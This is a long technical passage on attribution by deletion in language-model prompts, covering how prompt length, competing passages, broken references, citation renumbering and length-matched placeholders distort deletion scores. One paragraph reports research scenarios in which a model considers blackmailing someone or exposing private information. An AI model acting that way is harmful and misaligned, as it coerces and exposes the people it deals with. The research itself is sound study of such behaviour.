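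The individual figures are noisy. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's GSM8K accuracy with no filler was 70.6% in one condition and 64.2% in another. The variable-summation scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems and a standard error of up to 5 points. The large drops are reliable, but a difference of a few points between two columns could easily be noise.

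Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on variable summation. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The figures for Claude are hard to use because they include a 67.6-point loss on MMLU, and the rows for variable summation and HumanEval are identical in every entry, which suggests a copying error.

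Another experiment by Du and colleagues resembles an actual deletion. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Mistral solved 35.5% of the GSM8K problems. It solved 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant text and then answered from the copy alone. The same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when the prompt had no filler, so about 6 points of the 31-point gain probably came from the copying step and the rest from the shorter prompt.

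### Neutral text and competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that this research has blamed length for losses that have other causes. The experiments hide a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in the prompt and then ask for the river's code. The score is the log-probability of the correct number. For each trial, Liu built a short prompt containing only the evidence and the question, and three long prompts of equal length with the evidence in the same place:

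- The neutral prompt surrounds the evidence with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- The competing prompt surrounds it with sentences of the same form about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Some of them therefore name the river again and give it a different code.
- The masked prompt contains neutral filler, masked in the same way as in the study by Du and colleagues.

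The loss is the correct code's log-probability under the short prompt minus its log-probability under the long one, so it is on the same scale as a deletion drop. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's median loss was 0.004 nats with neutral numbers (the correct code became 0.4% less likely), 1.20 with the same numbers masked (about 3 times less likely) and 4.76 with competing sentences (more than 100 times less likely). Accuracy was 96–99% with visible neutral filler and 48–54% with masked filler. Masking the numeric filler lowered accuracy by 46 points. With competing sentences, accuracy was 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

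Three of the other four models also lost almost nothing to neutral filler, though Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

These results undermine the use of masked filler to measure the effect of length, because masking the filler did much more harm than leaving it visible. Liu attributes this to the long jump in position numbers that masking creates, a kind of jump that did not occur in training. Deleting a passage closes the gap, so it creates no jump. Attribution methods that mask a passage do create one, though a jump of 200 tokens is far smaller than those in these experiments.

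Most of the loss from competing sentences came from those that named the river. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models' average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats when no other sentence gave the river a code, and 1.38 to 3.24 nats when at least one did. Sentences that shared only the form of the evidence explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss rose with the number of rival codes as follows.

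| Rival codes for the river | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |

A prompt that gives the river two codes has no single right answer, so some of this loss isn't a failure. A model that split its probability evenly between the codes would lose 0.69 nats (ln 2). A model that gave one code, chosen at random, a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 would lose 1.20 nats on average. The measured loss of 1.37 nats is not far above that. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a contradiction strongly lowers the probability of a response than that competition makes models read badly.

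The study's retrieval experiments also use only one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival code, so at those lengths the study did not measure the effect of sentences that merely look similar.

### Where the two studies part

On MMLU, Liu largely reproduced the earlier result. With 30,000 masked tokens between the exam question and its options, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by 11 to 18 points on 1,000 questions. Liu also compared fillers on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens. The model answered 59.1% of questions correctly with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace caused no such drop at 2,048 tokens.

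Both studies found that masked filler lowers MMLU accuracy in models of this size, and that long runs of whitespace can be very harmful, which makes whitespace a poor choice of neutral text. They also found that small models can often retrieve a plainly stated fact from a long prompt. Du and colleagues showed this with their copying test, and Liu showed it with the river codes.

Du and colleagues take the masked result as the cleanest evidence that length alone hurts, since the model sees only the evidence and the question. Liu attributes it to the jump in positions and concludes that length has almost no effect on retrieval, though it may matter in reasoning. Liu's control with visible text is persuasive for retrieval, but on MMLU it stops at 4,096 tokens. The earlier study's essay condition, which used visible, ordinary prose containing no rival answers, lowered MMLU scores by 24.2 points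 for Llama and 20.3 for Mistral at 30,000 tokens. Something about long irrelevant prose therefore harms small models on tasks that need more than looking up a fact, whichever explanation of the masked result is right.

### Competition in the attention formula

Liu's explanation of competition starts from how attention turns scores into weights. Let s* be the attention score of the evidence and sⱼ the score of any other item in the prompt. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

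a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over everything else. This function is called the softmax. The shares add up to one, so any item that gains attention takes it from the others. Because the scores are exponents, an item whose score is far below the evidence's takes almost nothing, and one whose score is close takes nearly as much as the evidence does.

In an example with invented numbers, the evidence has a weight of 1, each of 1,000 unrelated tokens has a weight of 0.0001, and each competing statement has a weight of 0.8.

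| Other text in the prompt | Sum of the other weights | Share of attention on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| The same and 1 competitor | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| The same and 2 competitors | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| The same and 9 competitors | 7.3 | 0.12 |

Deleting 200 of the unrelated tokens from the first prompt raises the share from 0.91 to 0.93. Deleting the only competitor from the second prompt raises it from 0.53 to 0.91. Deleting one of the nine competitors from the last prompt raises it only from 0.120 to 0.133.

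A real model has many attention heads, separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt and averaged their attention on it in the long ones. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2 to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. These results are correlational, because Liu did not test whether changing the attention changes the loss.

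The formula also suggests that the first few competitors cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested this with natural passages. The study kept the prompt length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors, which are passages on the question's topic that do not contain the answer. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell steeply as that proportion rose from 0 to 10%, and only slowly after that. In one case, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss occurred in this first tenth, compared with 10% if the decline had been even.

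Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion mathematically in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. If competitors' scores vary randomly around an average, the highest of N scores grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log N), which is 2.1 for 10 competitors, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. The evidence needs a lead that grows at the same rate to keep its share of attention. In this model, N counts only items that could be confused with the evidence, so unrelated text adds length without increasing N. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed scores and a single attention step, which are strong simplifications.

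Gao and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with Liu's. In controlled experiments, filtering out distractors helped mainly by shortening the prompt, and removing hard distractors made much difference only when almost none were left. Liu's neutral filler consisted of numbers, unconnected words and a repeated sentence, which probably draw less attention than real passages. Added length may do little harm only when the added text is unusually easy to ignore.

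### Swapping strong competitors for weak ones

Contradictory river codes are an extreme form of competition. Retrieved passages more often share a topic with the evidence without contradicting it. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested this milder form in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, holding the number and length of passages fixed.

The researchers took questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers are spans of text from a passage. Each prompt contained 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which held the answer, in a random slot. In the strong condition, the other 19 were the snippets ranked highest for the question by BM25, a search method that scores text by the words it shares with the query. In the weak condition, the researchers kept four of these 19 and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked snippets from the same collection.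 They excluded any other snippet that contained the answer. Exact match in the table is the percentage of answers that match the reference word for word.

| Model | Snippets | Exact match (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Answer snippet only | 52.5 | 0.704 |
| Phi-2 | 19 strong competitors | 24.5 | 0.459 |
| Phi-2 | 4 strong, 15 weak | 30.5 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer snippet only | 51.5 | 0.683 |
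| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 strong competitors | 22.0 | 0.387 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 strong, 15 weak | 26.5 | 0.455 |

The swap raised exact match by 6.0 points for Phi-2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.0) and by 4.5 points for Qwen (−0.5 to 9.5). The F1 gains were more reliable, with intervals that excluded zero for both models. Length cannot explain the difference, since both kinds of prompt had 20 snippets and nearly the same number of tokens.

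Phi-2 lost 28 points when 19 strong competitors joined the answer snippet, but the swap recovered only 6 of them. The four remaining strong competitors may account for much of the rest, which would fit the steep early decline that Gao and colleagues found, but so may the extra length. A prompt with 19 weak snippets and no strong ones would have helped to separate these explanations. The effect was also fragile. When Repantis and colleagues used 80-word snippets with Qwen, the gain in exact match vanished and the gain in F1 shrank from 0.068 to 0.020. They suggest that longer snippets make it clearer which one contains the answer.

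### Newer models

These experiments used small models, and the effects seem to be smaller in recent commercial ones. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents, first with the source document alone and then with two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The accuracy of gpt-5-mini was 76.3% with the source alone, 74.8% with four documents chosen without regard to topic and 70.7% with four on the same topic. Four extra documents roughly tripled the length of the prompt, so the added length lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy only a little, and competition from documents on the same topic lowered it somewhat more. For gemini-3.5-flash, accuracy stayed between 71.1 and 73.3% throughout. The researchers ran each condition once, so they claim only the direction of the difference between the two kinds of document, not its precise size.

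*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closest to testing a real deletion, because it removed text from long prompts and kept everything the answer required. On BABILong, which hides simple factual sentences in the text of books, cutting prompts to a quarter of their length raised accuracy by 8.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained only 0.8 and 1.7 points, which could easily be noise. Arjmandi attributes both small gains to a ceiling effect. That fits GPT-5.5, which scored over 90%, but Opus scored about 72% and had room to improve.

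In the same study, cutting the middle out of the prompts without checking its content lowered accuracy on BABILong by 43.3 points for Opus and 61.3 for GPT-5.5, mostly because the cuts removed necessary facts. Even the careful method sometimes removed something useful. On a task where the model must reproduce an earlier reply from a long conversation, Sonnet scored 11.2 points lower with the shortened prompts. Arjmandi suspects that the discarded turns had provided context.

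There is little evidence at much greater lengths. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs, found no significant change in accuracy for GPT-5.6-Luna or Gemini-3.8-Flash between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, however, so the sample may have been too small to confirm a real decline.

### What competition does to a deletion score

Deleting a passage that competes with the evidence can raise the probability of the response, which makes the passage's deletion drop negative. In Liu's results, the average loss was 1.37 nats on prompts with one rival code and 0.03 on prompts with none. Deleting a single rival should therefore produce a deletion drop of about −1.34, making the response almost four times as likely. This estimate compares average losses in different prompts, because Liu did not delete the rivals one at a time.

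A negative score of this kind is a correct measurement of the content effect, because the rival's words made the response less likely. The irrelevant tenth passage in the earlier example also had a negative score, but that came from moving the evidence into a better slot. A tester can't distinguish the two cases by the sign alone, but can usually do so by reading the passage, since a rival has to contain something that bears on the answer.

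Competition can also make a useful passage look less useful. Suppose a passage gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened and 1926 as the year the old ferry service began. The first date supports the response "1931" and the second competes with it. If the first adds 0.9 nats to the response's log-probability and the second subtracts 0.6, deleting the passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.3. The drop also understates a passage's contribution when a response draws on two passages, because deleting one leaves more attention for the other.

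Single deletions are especially misleading when there are several competing passages. In Liu's table, going from three competing passages to two lowers the loss from 2.48 to 2.24 nats, so each of the three would score about −0.24. Deleting all three would raise the log-probability by about 2.45 nats, making the response nearly 12 times more likely. A developer who saw only the three small scores might conclude that none of the passages mattered much. The larger effect of deleting passages together is probably one reason why ContextCite's pruning, which removes many sentences at once, improved answers on prompts full of distractors.

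Random halving gives a different figure for the same passage because it sometimes removes the other rivals too. With three rivals in the original prompt, averaging over whether the other two are present gives each rival an effect of about −0.83 nats, more than three times its single-deletion score. Both figures are valid, but single deletion measures the passage's influence in the prompt the model actually saw, while random halving measures its influence when half the text is missing.

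### One short passage or half the prompt

The measured effects of length concern thousands of tokens, but most deletion tests remove far fewer. In the whitespace condition of the study by Du and colleagues, 3,750 tokens lowered the two small models' accuracy by 7.6 points on average. If that loss built up evenly, a 200-token passage would account for about 0.4 points, and deleting half of a 7,500-token prompt could change accuracy by nearly 20 times as much. This is an inference from experiments on long filler, none of which measured the effect of a single passage's length.

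However, the loss may not grow evenly with length. In the masked condition, Llama lost 11.3 points on MMLU with the first 3,750 tokens and only 9.8 more with the next 26,250. If the loss is steepest at the start, one passage would matter more in a short prompt than the average suggests.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports sizeable effects from a single irrelevant sentence in models without instruction training. In the main example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" in front lowered the score of "Berlin", before conversion to probabilities, by 2.3. The single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. These changes aren't deletion drops, because the probability of "Berlin" also depends on how the scores of other words change. The experiment also compares the prompt alone with the prompt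 plus one sentence, which is more like deleting the only passage than going from ten passages to nine. The inference about short passages is therefore safest when many others remain.

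## Broken references, labels and discourse

Deleting part of ordinary prose changes its length and the position of what remains, and it can also change the meaning, because writers refer back to what they have just written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among ContextCite's limitations and give a three-sentence example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie in the full text, but to John if the second sentence is deleted.

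### What breaks at the gap

Deletion can damage the remaining text in several ways. The examples are invented, except for Charlie's.

- A phrase loses its referent. Deleting "The builders coated the cables with zinc" leaves "This method doubled their life", with no method in sight.
- A pronoun gains a new referent, as "He" does when Charlie's sentence goes.
- A connective has nothing to answer. Without "Planners expected light traffic", the next sentence, "However, 12,000 cars crossed on the first day", contrasts with whatever now comes before it.
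- A heading loses its body. Deleting the only paragraph under "Accidents" leaves that heading directly above "Tolls", as if there had been no accidents.
- A count becomes wrong. The instructions mention "the five documents below" and the prompt contains four.
- The numbering skips, so the passages run [1], [2], [4].

A new referent is probably the most harmful of these, because it leaves a fluent, false statement with no sign of error. A model may give less weight to the obviously incomplete sentence that a missing referent leaves.

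Whether this damage belongs to the content effect or the disruption effect depends on the response. If the question is who visits San Francisco and the response is "Charlie", the sentence about Charlie supplied the name, so a large deletion drop correctly measures its content. If the question is instead whether John travels, the response might be "The text doesn't say", with a probability of 0.9. Deleting Charlie's sentence makes the text imply that John visits San Francisco, and the probability might fall to 0.2. This drop of 1.5 nats is disruption, because the deleted sentence contains nothing about John.

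Tables and web pages depend on their surroundings even more than prose does. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, describe a question-answering system for company wikis. In their example, a user asks what Alice has to do after the October meeting. In the meeting notes, her table row gives one task and an asterisk, the footnote gives another task, and only the page title gives the date. Deleting the title or the footnote would leave her row intact but make it much less useful.

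### When the response cites a label

Many prompts number their passages and ask the model to cite them. The citation is then part of the response, so the tester scores it along with the words. Suppose a prompt has four passages: [1] the bridge's repainting, [2] its engineer, [3] its opening date and [4] the old ferry, and the response is "The bridge opened in 1931 [3]".

The tester deletes the engineer passage, and the software that builds the prompt renumbers the rest. The passage with the opening date is now [2], and the ferry passage is [3]. A model that cites correctly would now output "1931 [2]". The probability of the original response drops sharply, although the model still takes the same date from the same sentence.

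The tester can split the drop in log-probability into one part for the words and one for the label, because log-probabilities add over tokens. In an invented example, the full prompt gives the words a probability of 0.80 and the label 0.95.

| Deleted passage | Numbering afterwards | Drop for the words | Drop for the label | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer [2] | Renumbered | 0.01 | 3.17 | 3.18 |
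| Engineer [2] | Unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Opening date [3] | Renumbered | 2.59 | 1.15 | 3.74 |
| Opening date [3] | Unchanged | 2.59 | 3.86 | 6.45 |
| Ferry [4] | Same either way | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

When the remaining passages are renumbered after each deletion, the engineer passage scores 3.18 nats, almost as much as the passage that contains the answer. The repainting passage would score about the same. The ferry passage scores nearly zero because it comes after the cited passage, so deleting it doesn't change the cited passage's number. A tester who sees high scores for every passage up to the cited one and low scores after it should check whether the software renumbers the passages.

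Keeping the original numbers corrects the scores of passages that the response does not cite, but the score of the cited passage still includes a label effect. Once the passage with the opening date is deleted, nothing in the prompt carries the label [3], so the model is unlikely to output it whatever the passage said. The drop for the words, 2.59 nats, is therefore the better measure of whether the answer depends on the passage. Scoring the words and the label separately also shows when a model learned the date in training and only added a citation, because the log-probability of the words then drops by almost nothing while that of the label drops by several nats.

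Label drops add up across the citations in a response, though probably not in full. The tester feeds the original response back to the model one token at a time, so the first "[3]" gives the model evidence of the old numbering before it reaches the next citation.

A tester who cannot prevent the renumbering can update the labels in the response to match, for example by scoring "1931 [2]" under the shortened prompt. Methods that compare the citations in a fresh answer with those in the original, such as Faizan and Alharthi's, need the same relabeling. Relabeling fails in both cases when the deleted passage is the one cited, because it has no new number.

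Labels inside the passages are more robust to deletion. Saha Roy and colleagues turn each table row into a passage that begins with its row and table number, such as "Row 7 in Table 1". Deleting row 6 doesn't change the label on row 7.

### Sentence, passage or section

Smaller units tend to depend more on their neighbours. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words instead of sentences, its linear model predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately. They suggest this is because a statement may rely on many separate words, and because words depend on one another much more strongly than sentences do.

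Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much text depends on earlier sentences. Barenholtz scored how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted a stretch of text, then removed one earlier sentence at a time and scored the same stretch again. When the removed sentence was within 32 tokens of the stretch, removal made the prediction worse in about 90% of cases. Beyond 500 tokens, the figure was 55–60%, not far above the 50% expected if removal helped as often as it hurt. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had slightly more influence than their distance would predict. Barenholtz links this to predictions getting worse when sentences that introduce recurring characters or things are removed.

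Barenholtz's documents were continuous texts. Ten passages from ten websites presumably depend on one another far less, but the sentences within each passage are probably as closely linked as those in Barenholtz's documents. Deleting a whole retrieved passage therefore breaks little apart from labels and counts, while deleting a sentence from the middle of one is riskier.

| Unit deleted | What usually breaks | Main drawback |
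|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Pronouns, connectives, "this method" | The next sentence may change its meaning |
| Passage | Labels, counts, references to other passages | The score doesn't show which sentence mattered |
| Section | References such as "as shown above" | Other text moves the farthest and the prompt shrinks the most |

ContextCite's random halving breaks many more links than a single deletion does. A gap opens wherever a surviving sentence comes before a deleted one, which happens in about a quarter of adjacent pairs if each sentence has an even chance of deletion. About half of the prompts end in a gap, which creates no seam because no text follows it, so a text of n sentences has about (n − 1)/4 − 1/2 seams on average. The 42 sentences of a typical HotpotQA context would have about ten seams if they formed one continuous text, whereas a single deletion creates at most one. Half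 of the surviving sentences have also lost the sentence just before them. ContextCite's linear model averages over many such prompts, but it has no separate term for a pronoun whose meaning depends on which sentences survive.

### Coherent and shuffled text

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested models on questions whose answer was in one sentence hidden in a long text, made either of essays by Paul Graham or of research papers. Across 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, performance was better when the surrounding sentences were shuffled than when they were in their natural order. If models relied heavily on the flow of a long prompt, shuffling should have made them worse at using it.

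They had expected the hidden sentence to stand out more when it interrupted a coherent essay, so the result surprised them. They don't offer a firm explanation. A flowing argument may draw more of the model's attention than a jumble of sentences does, but they did not test this.

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) kept the key facts for each question and replaced the rest of the context with unrelated Paul Graham essays. For Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the gap between the two versions was 7.9% on simple retrieval and reached 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks. The paper attributes the gap to models exploiting incoherence as a shortcut, which implies that the facts were easier to use among the unrelated essays. The swap probably also removed text that competed with the key facts, so coherence may account for only part of the gap.

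Both experiments left the evidence intact. They suggest that an abrupt transition between two irrelevant passages does little harm and may even help slightly. They don't show what happens when the sentence containing the answer begins with "He" and the deletion has removed the name it refers to.

A tester can measure how much the order of a text matters without removing any of it. Wald (2026), in *Learning from Context*, does this in a paper on text-generating diffusion models. "Leave-one-out" in its subtitle refers to predicting a token without that token's own noisy input, which is unrelated to deleting passages. But its appendix contains a useful test. Wald chose words in short texts and measured how well GPT-2-large predicted each of them from three versions of the preceding text:

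- the full text
- only the last k tokens
- the full text with the older words shuffled, but with the first word and the last k tokens in place.

The shuffled version has the same length and words as the full one, so any loss from shuffling comes from the changed order. The truncated version loses the order, words and length at once. The average losses on real text, in nats, were as follows.

| Recent tokens kept (k) | Loss from truncating | Loss from shuffling |
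|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.77 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 5.51 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 4.83 | 0.17 |

Order accounts for only 4 to 13% of the truncation loss. Losing the information in the older words explains only part of the rest, because Wald notes that truncation also creates an abrupt start and can disrupt the model's predictions through its position numbers. Another result from the same test suggests that these side effects are large. One of Wald's generators produced text so poor that two AI judges found none of 300 samples acceptable. Shuffling the older words in those samples did no harm, yet truncating them still caused a loss of 3.35 nats at k = 4. Repeated words and a shared topic may explain part of that loss, but it is hard to attribute all of it to lost meaning because the text had so little.

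The same idea works inside a deletion test. The tester shuffles the words within the passage, which keeps its length and position unchanged, and scores the response again. A large loss shows that the response depends on how the passage arranges its words, for example on who did what to whom. The passage may still be relevant if the loss is small, because a string such as "1931" survives the shuffle and the model may still find it. Shuffling whole sentences tests only the links between them.

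### Checking the seam

A tester can look for damage in the text itself before looking at the response. Let B be the text before the deleted passage, D the passage, and A the first few dozen tokens after it. The seam score is

log P(A | B, D) − log P(A | B),

which measures how much less predictable the following text becomes without the passage. Dividing by the number of tokens in A makes seams comparable. The score needs no extra runs if the software returns log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the response. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) used a similar design to test whether models can tell coherent dialogues from incoherent ones: it shuffled the earlier turns, kept the last turn fixed, and measured how surprising that turn became.

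Barenholtz found that shuffling the earlier sentences made the target text harder to predict mainly at short range, and that the effect approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. This suggests that making A 30 to 100 tokens long would catch most of the broken links between sentences.

A high seam score is ambiguous, because an informative passage also makes later text more predictable. Suppose the passage introduces an engineer called Ada Brandt and the next one begins "Brandt also designed the harbour lock". Without the first passage, the probability of "Brandt" might fall from 0.3 to 0.0001, a difference of 8 nats on one word, or about 0.27 nats per token over a 30-token window. The deletion hasn't broken anything, since anyone can follow the second passage without the first. As Barenholtz's 90% figure shows, almost any sentence makes the next few dozen tokens easier to predict, so a positive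 seam score is normal in running text.

A low seam score can also be wrong. After "John lives in Boston", a sentence beginning "He sometimes visits" is predictable, so the score for Charlie's sentence would be close to zero even though the deletion attached a false claim to John. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found evidence of such coherence illusions, in which an incoherent text seems coherent, in ten language models exposed to Dutch. The paper links them to interference from similar material, such as an earlier phrase that resembles what the sentence needs. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could still recover information about coherence, so the damage may be detectable in those states even when the word probabilities look normal.

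The seam score is therefore best used to choose which deletions to read by hand. At the token level, a loss concentrated on a new name or number suggests missing information, while a loss on "however", "this method" or "the latter" suggests a broken link. When both neighbours come from unrelated sources, the score should be near zero, and a high score is a reason to check whether the passages were really independent.

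### Repairs and what they cost

Keeping the remaining passages' original labels after a deletion is the easiest repair, and a tester should almost always do it. It leaves a visible gap in the numbering, which could lead the model to treat the prompt as incomplete. Labels with no natural order, such as [K7] and [Q2], avoid the gap, and writing "the documents below" instead of stating how many there are avoids a wrong count. But the model has to generate the original response from a prompt that already uses these labels and this wording, so the test no longer describes a deployed system whose prompts use ordinary numbers.

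**Deleting dependent sentences together** avoids leaving a pronoun without its referent. If "He sometimes visits San Francisco" needs the sentence about Charlie, the tester deletes both, and the drop in log-probability measures their combined effect. To separate the two effects, the tester can also delete only the "He" sentence and take the difference between the two log-probabilities. That difference measures the effect of Charlie's sentence in a text where no pronoun depends on it, so it leaves out whatever the sentence contributed by explaining who "He" was. In a narrative, where most sentences refer back to the same few people, the group of dependent sentences can grow until it covers the whole passage.

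**One repair is to rewrite passages so that they stand alone.** *Decontextualization* (2021) trained a model to edit Wikipedia sentences so that they make sense out of context, and compared it with a system that only resolves references. The training data has three categories: sentences that need no edit, sentences that an edit can fix, and sentences that can't feasibly be fixed. Some passages therefore can't be repaired this way.

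Rewriting also copies information. Once "He" becomes "Charlie", the name appears twice, and deleting one sentence no longer removes it. Saha Roy and colleagues' system copies more. It attaches the page title, the previous heading and the neighbouring pieces of text to every piece, which makes most pieces fairly self-contained and improved its performance. But if the system retrieves three neighbouring pieces, the middle one's text appears in all three, and deleting that piece leaves two copies. The system groups near-duplicates and deletes each group together, which handles some of this repetition but makes the scores less precise.

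A tester can also rewrite a single broken reference to measure the damage it causes. In the example about whether John travels, deleting Charlie's sentence lowered the response's probability from 0.9 to 0.2. The tester then changes "He" to "Charlie" in the shortened prompt and scores the response again. If the probability rises to 0.88, the drop shrinks from 1.50 nats to 0.02, so nearly all of the original drop came from the broken reference. This doesn't work when the question is who visits San Francisco, because the edit puts the answer back into the prompt. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) makes the opposite edit to study how people read, keeping the text fluent but making its references ambiguous. A tester could use that edit to measure how much a broken reference matters when no sentence is missing.

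Instead of repairing the text after the gap, a tester can have the model **resample** it. Researchers developed this method for chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used 20 solutions to mathematics problems from a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. They cut the reasoning off just before a given sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. The new text follows naturally from what comes before the cut, so there is no abrupt break.

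Resampling takes far more computation than deletion. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations for every sentence of an average solution takes 14,400 runs and roughly 30 million generated tokens, whereas deletion takes 144 runs that generate nothing. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling is also less local, since it changes all the later reasoning and can't show how one sentence affected another. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a method closer to deletion, which blocks all attention to a sentence but leaves the later text unchanged. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The methods seem to measure different things, although noise in the resampling scores would also lower the correlation.

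Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, give a reason to be wary of text that doesn't fit its surroundings. They studied scenarios in which a model considers blackmailing someone or exposing private information, and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other reasoning traces barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 to 27.6% of the handwritten or transplanted sentences had no effect on the text right after them, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

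These were insertions, but a deletion also leaves text that was written to follow something else. A model may react to the mismatch, or ignore that text, in ways that have little to do with the missing content.

Most of the method doesn't carry over to prompts built from documents, because the text after the gap comes from outside the model and resampling it would replace real evidence with invented evidence. The method does suit conversation histories and agent transcripts, where the model wrote much of the later text itself. A tester can delete an early message and have the model regenerate its later ones, but later tool results and user replies may no longer fit, and the tester may have to rerun the tools.

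Macar and colleagues also found that a model often restates a deleted idea later in its reasoning, so they resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. Planning sentences were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone. When a passage is deleted from a prompt, the same fact can remain in another passage or in the response itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the tester deletes the passage with the birth year, the first sentence becomes much less likely. The second may not, because the model can still read the year in the first. Anyone scoring a long response should therefore measure the drop in probability for each sentence and generate some new responses to see whether the fact still appears.

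## Replacing a passage instead of deleting it

A tester can replace a passage with a placeholder of the same length instead of deleting it. The remaining text then keeps its positions, labels and distances, and the prompt keeps its length. ContextCite mentions this alternative in a footnote. However, the model also processes the placeholder, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing passage.

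### Building a length-matched prompt

The procedure has five steps.

1. Tokenize the intact prompt exactly as the model receives it, and mark the tokens that belong to the passage, leaving out its label.
2. Write a placeholder with the same number of tokens. Count them with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because another model's tokenizer may split the same text differently.
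3. Put the placeholder in the original slot, after the original label.
4. Tokenize the whole new prompt and compare it with the intact one, token by token. Everything outside the slot should consist of the same tokens at the same positions.
5. Score the original response under the intact prompt, the prompt with the placeholder and the prompt with the passage deleted.

Step 4 is necessary because tokens can merge at the edge of a passage. Some tokenizers have a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line. Suppose the passage and the placeholder each have 200 tokens when counted alone, but only the passage ends in a full stop. In the prompt, that full stop merges with the blank line after it, so the passage and its blank line take up 200 tokens. The placeholder and its blank line take up 201, so all later text moves by one position.

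*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the same check because it copies internal activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, which only works if the positions line up. The researchers compared the two prompts token by token, excluded every example in which the lengths differed, and left out corruptions that drop or add text. A tester with only one prompt can't exclude it, and should instead add or cut words in the placeholder until the lengths match.

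Scoring a placeholder for each passage nearly doubles the number of model runs that deletion needs.

Keeping the label helps when the response cites passages. If a placeholder appears under the label [3], the model can still cite that number, so less of the drop comes from the missing label.

A placeholder does not repair broken references. If neutral text replaces the sentence about Charlie, the "He" in "He sometimes visits San Francisco" still has no referent, and a man's name in the placeholder would give it the wrong one. Placeholders are therefore better suited to whole passages than to sentences in running prose.

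### Splitting the deletion drop

The three scores from step 5 divide the deletion drop into two parts. Adding and subtracting the score with the placeholder gives

f(C) − f(C without passage) = [f(C) − f(C with placeholder)] + [f(C with placeholder) − f(C without passage)].

The first bracketed term is the replacement drop, the log-probability the response loses when the placeholder replaces the passage. The second is the remainder, the additional log-probability it loses when the placeholder is also removed and the gap closes. The identity holds for any placeholder because the score with the placeholder cancels. The values below are invented.

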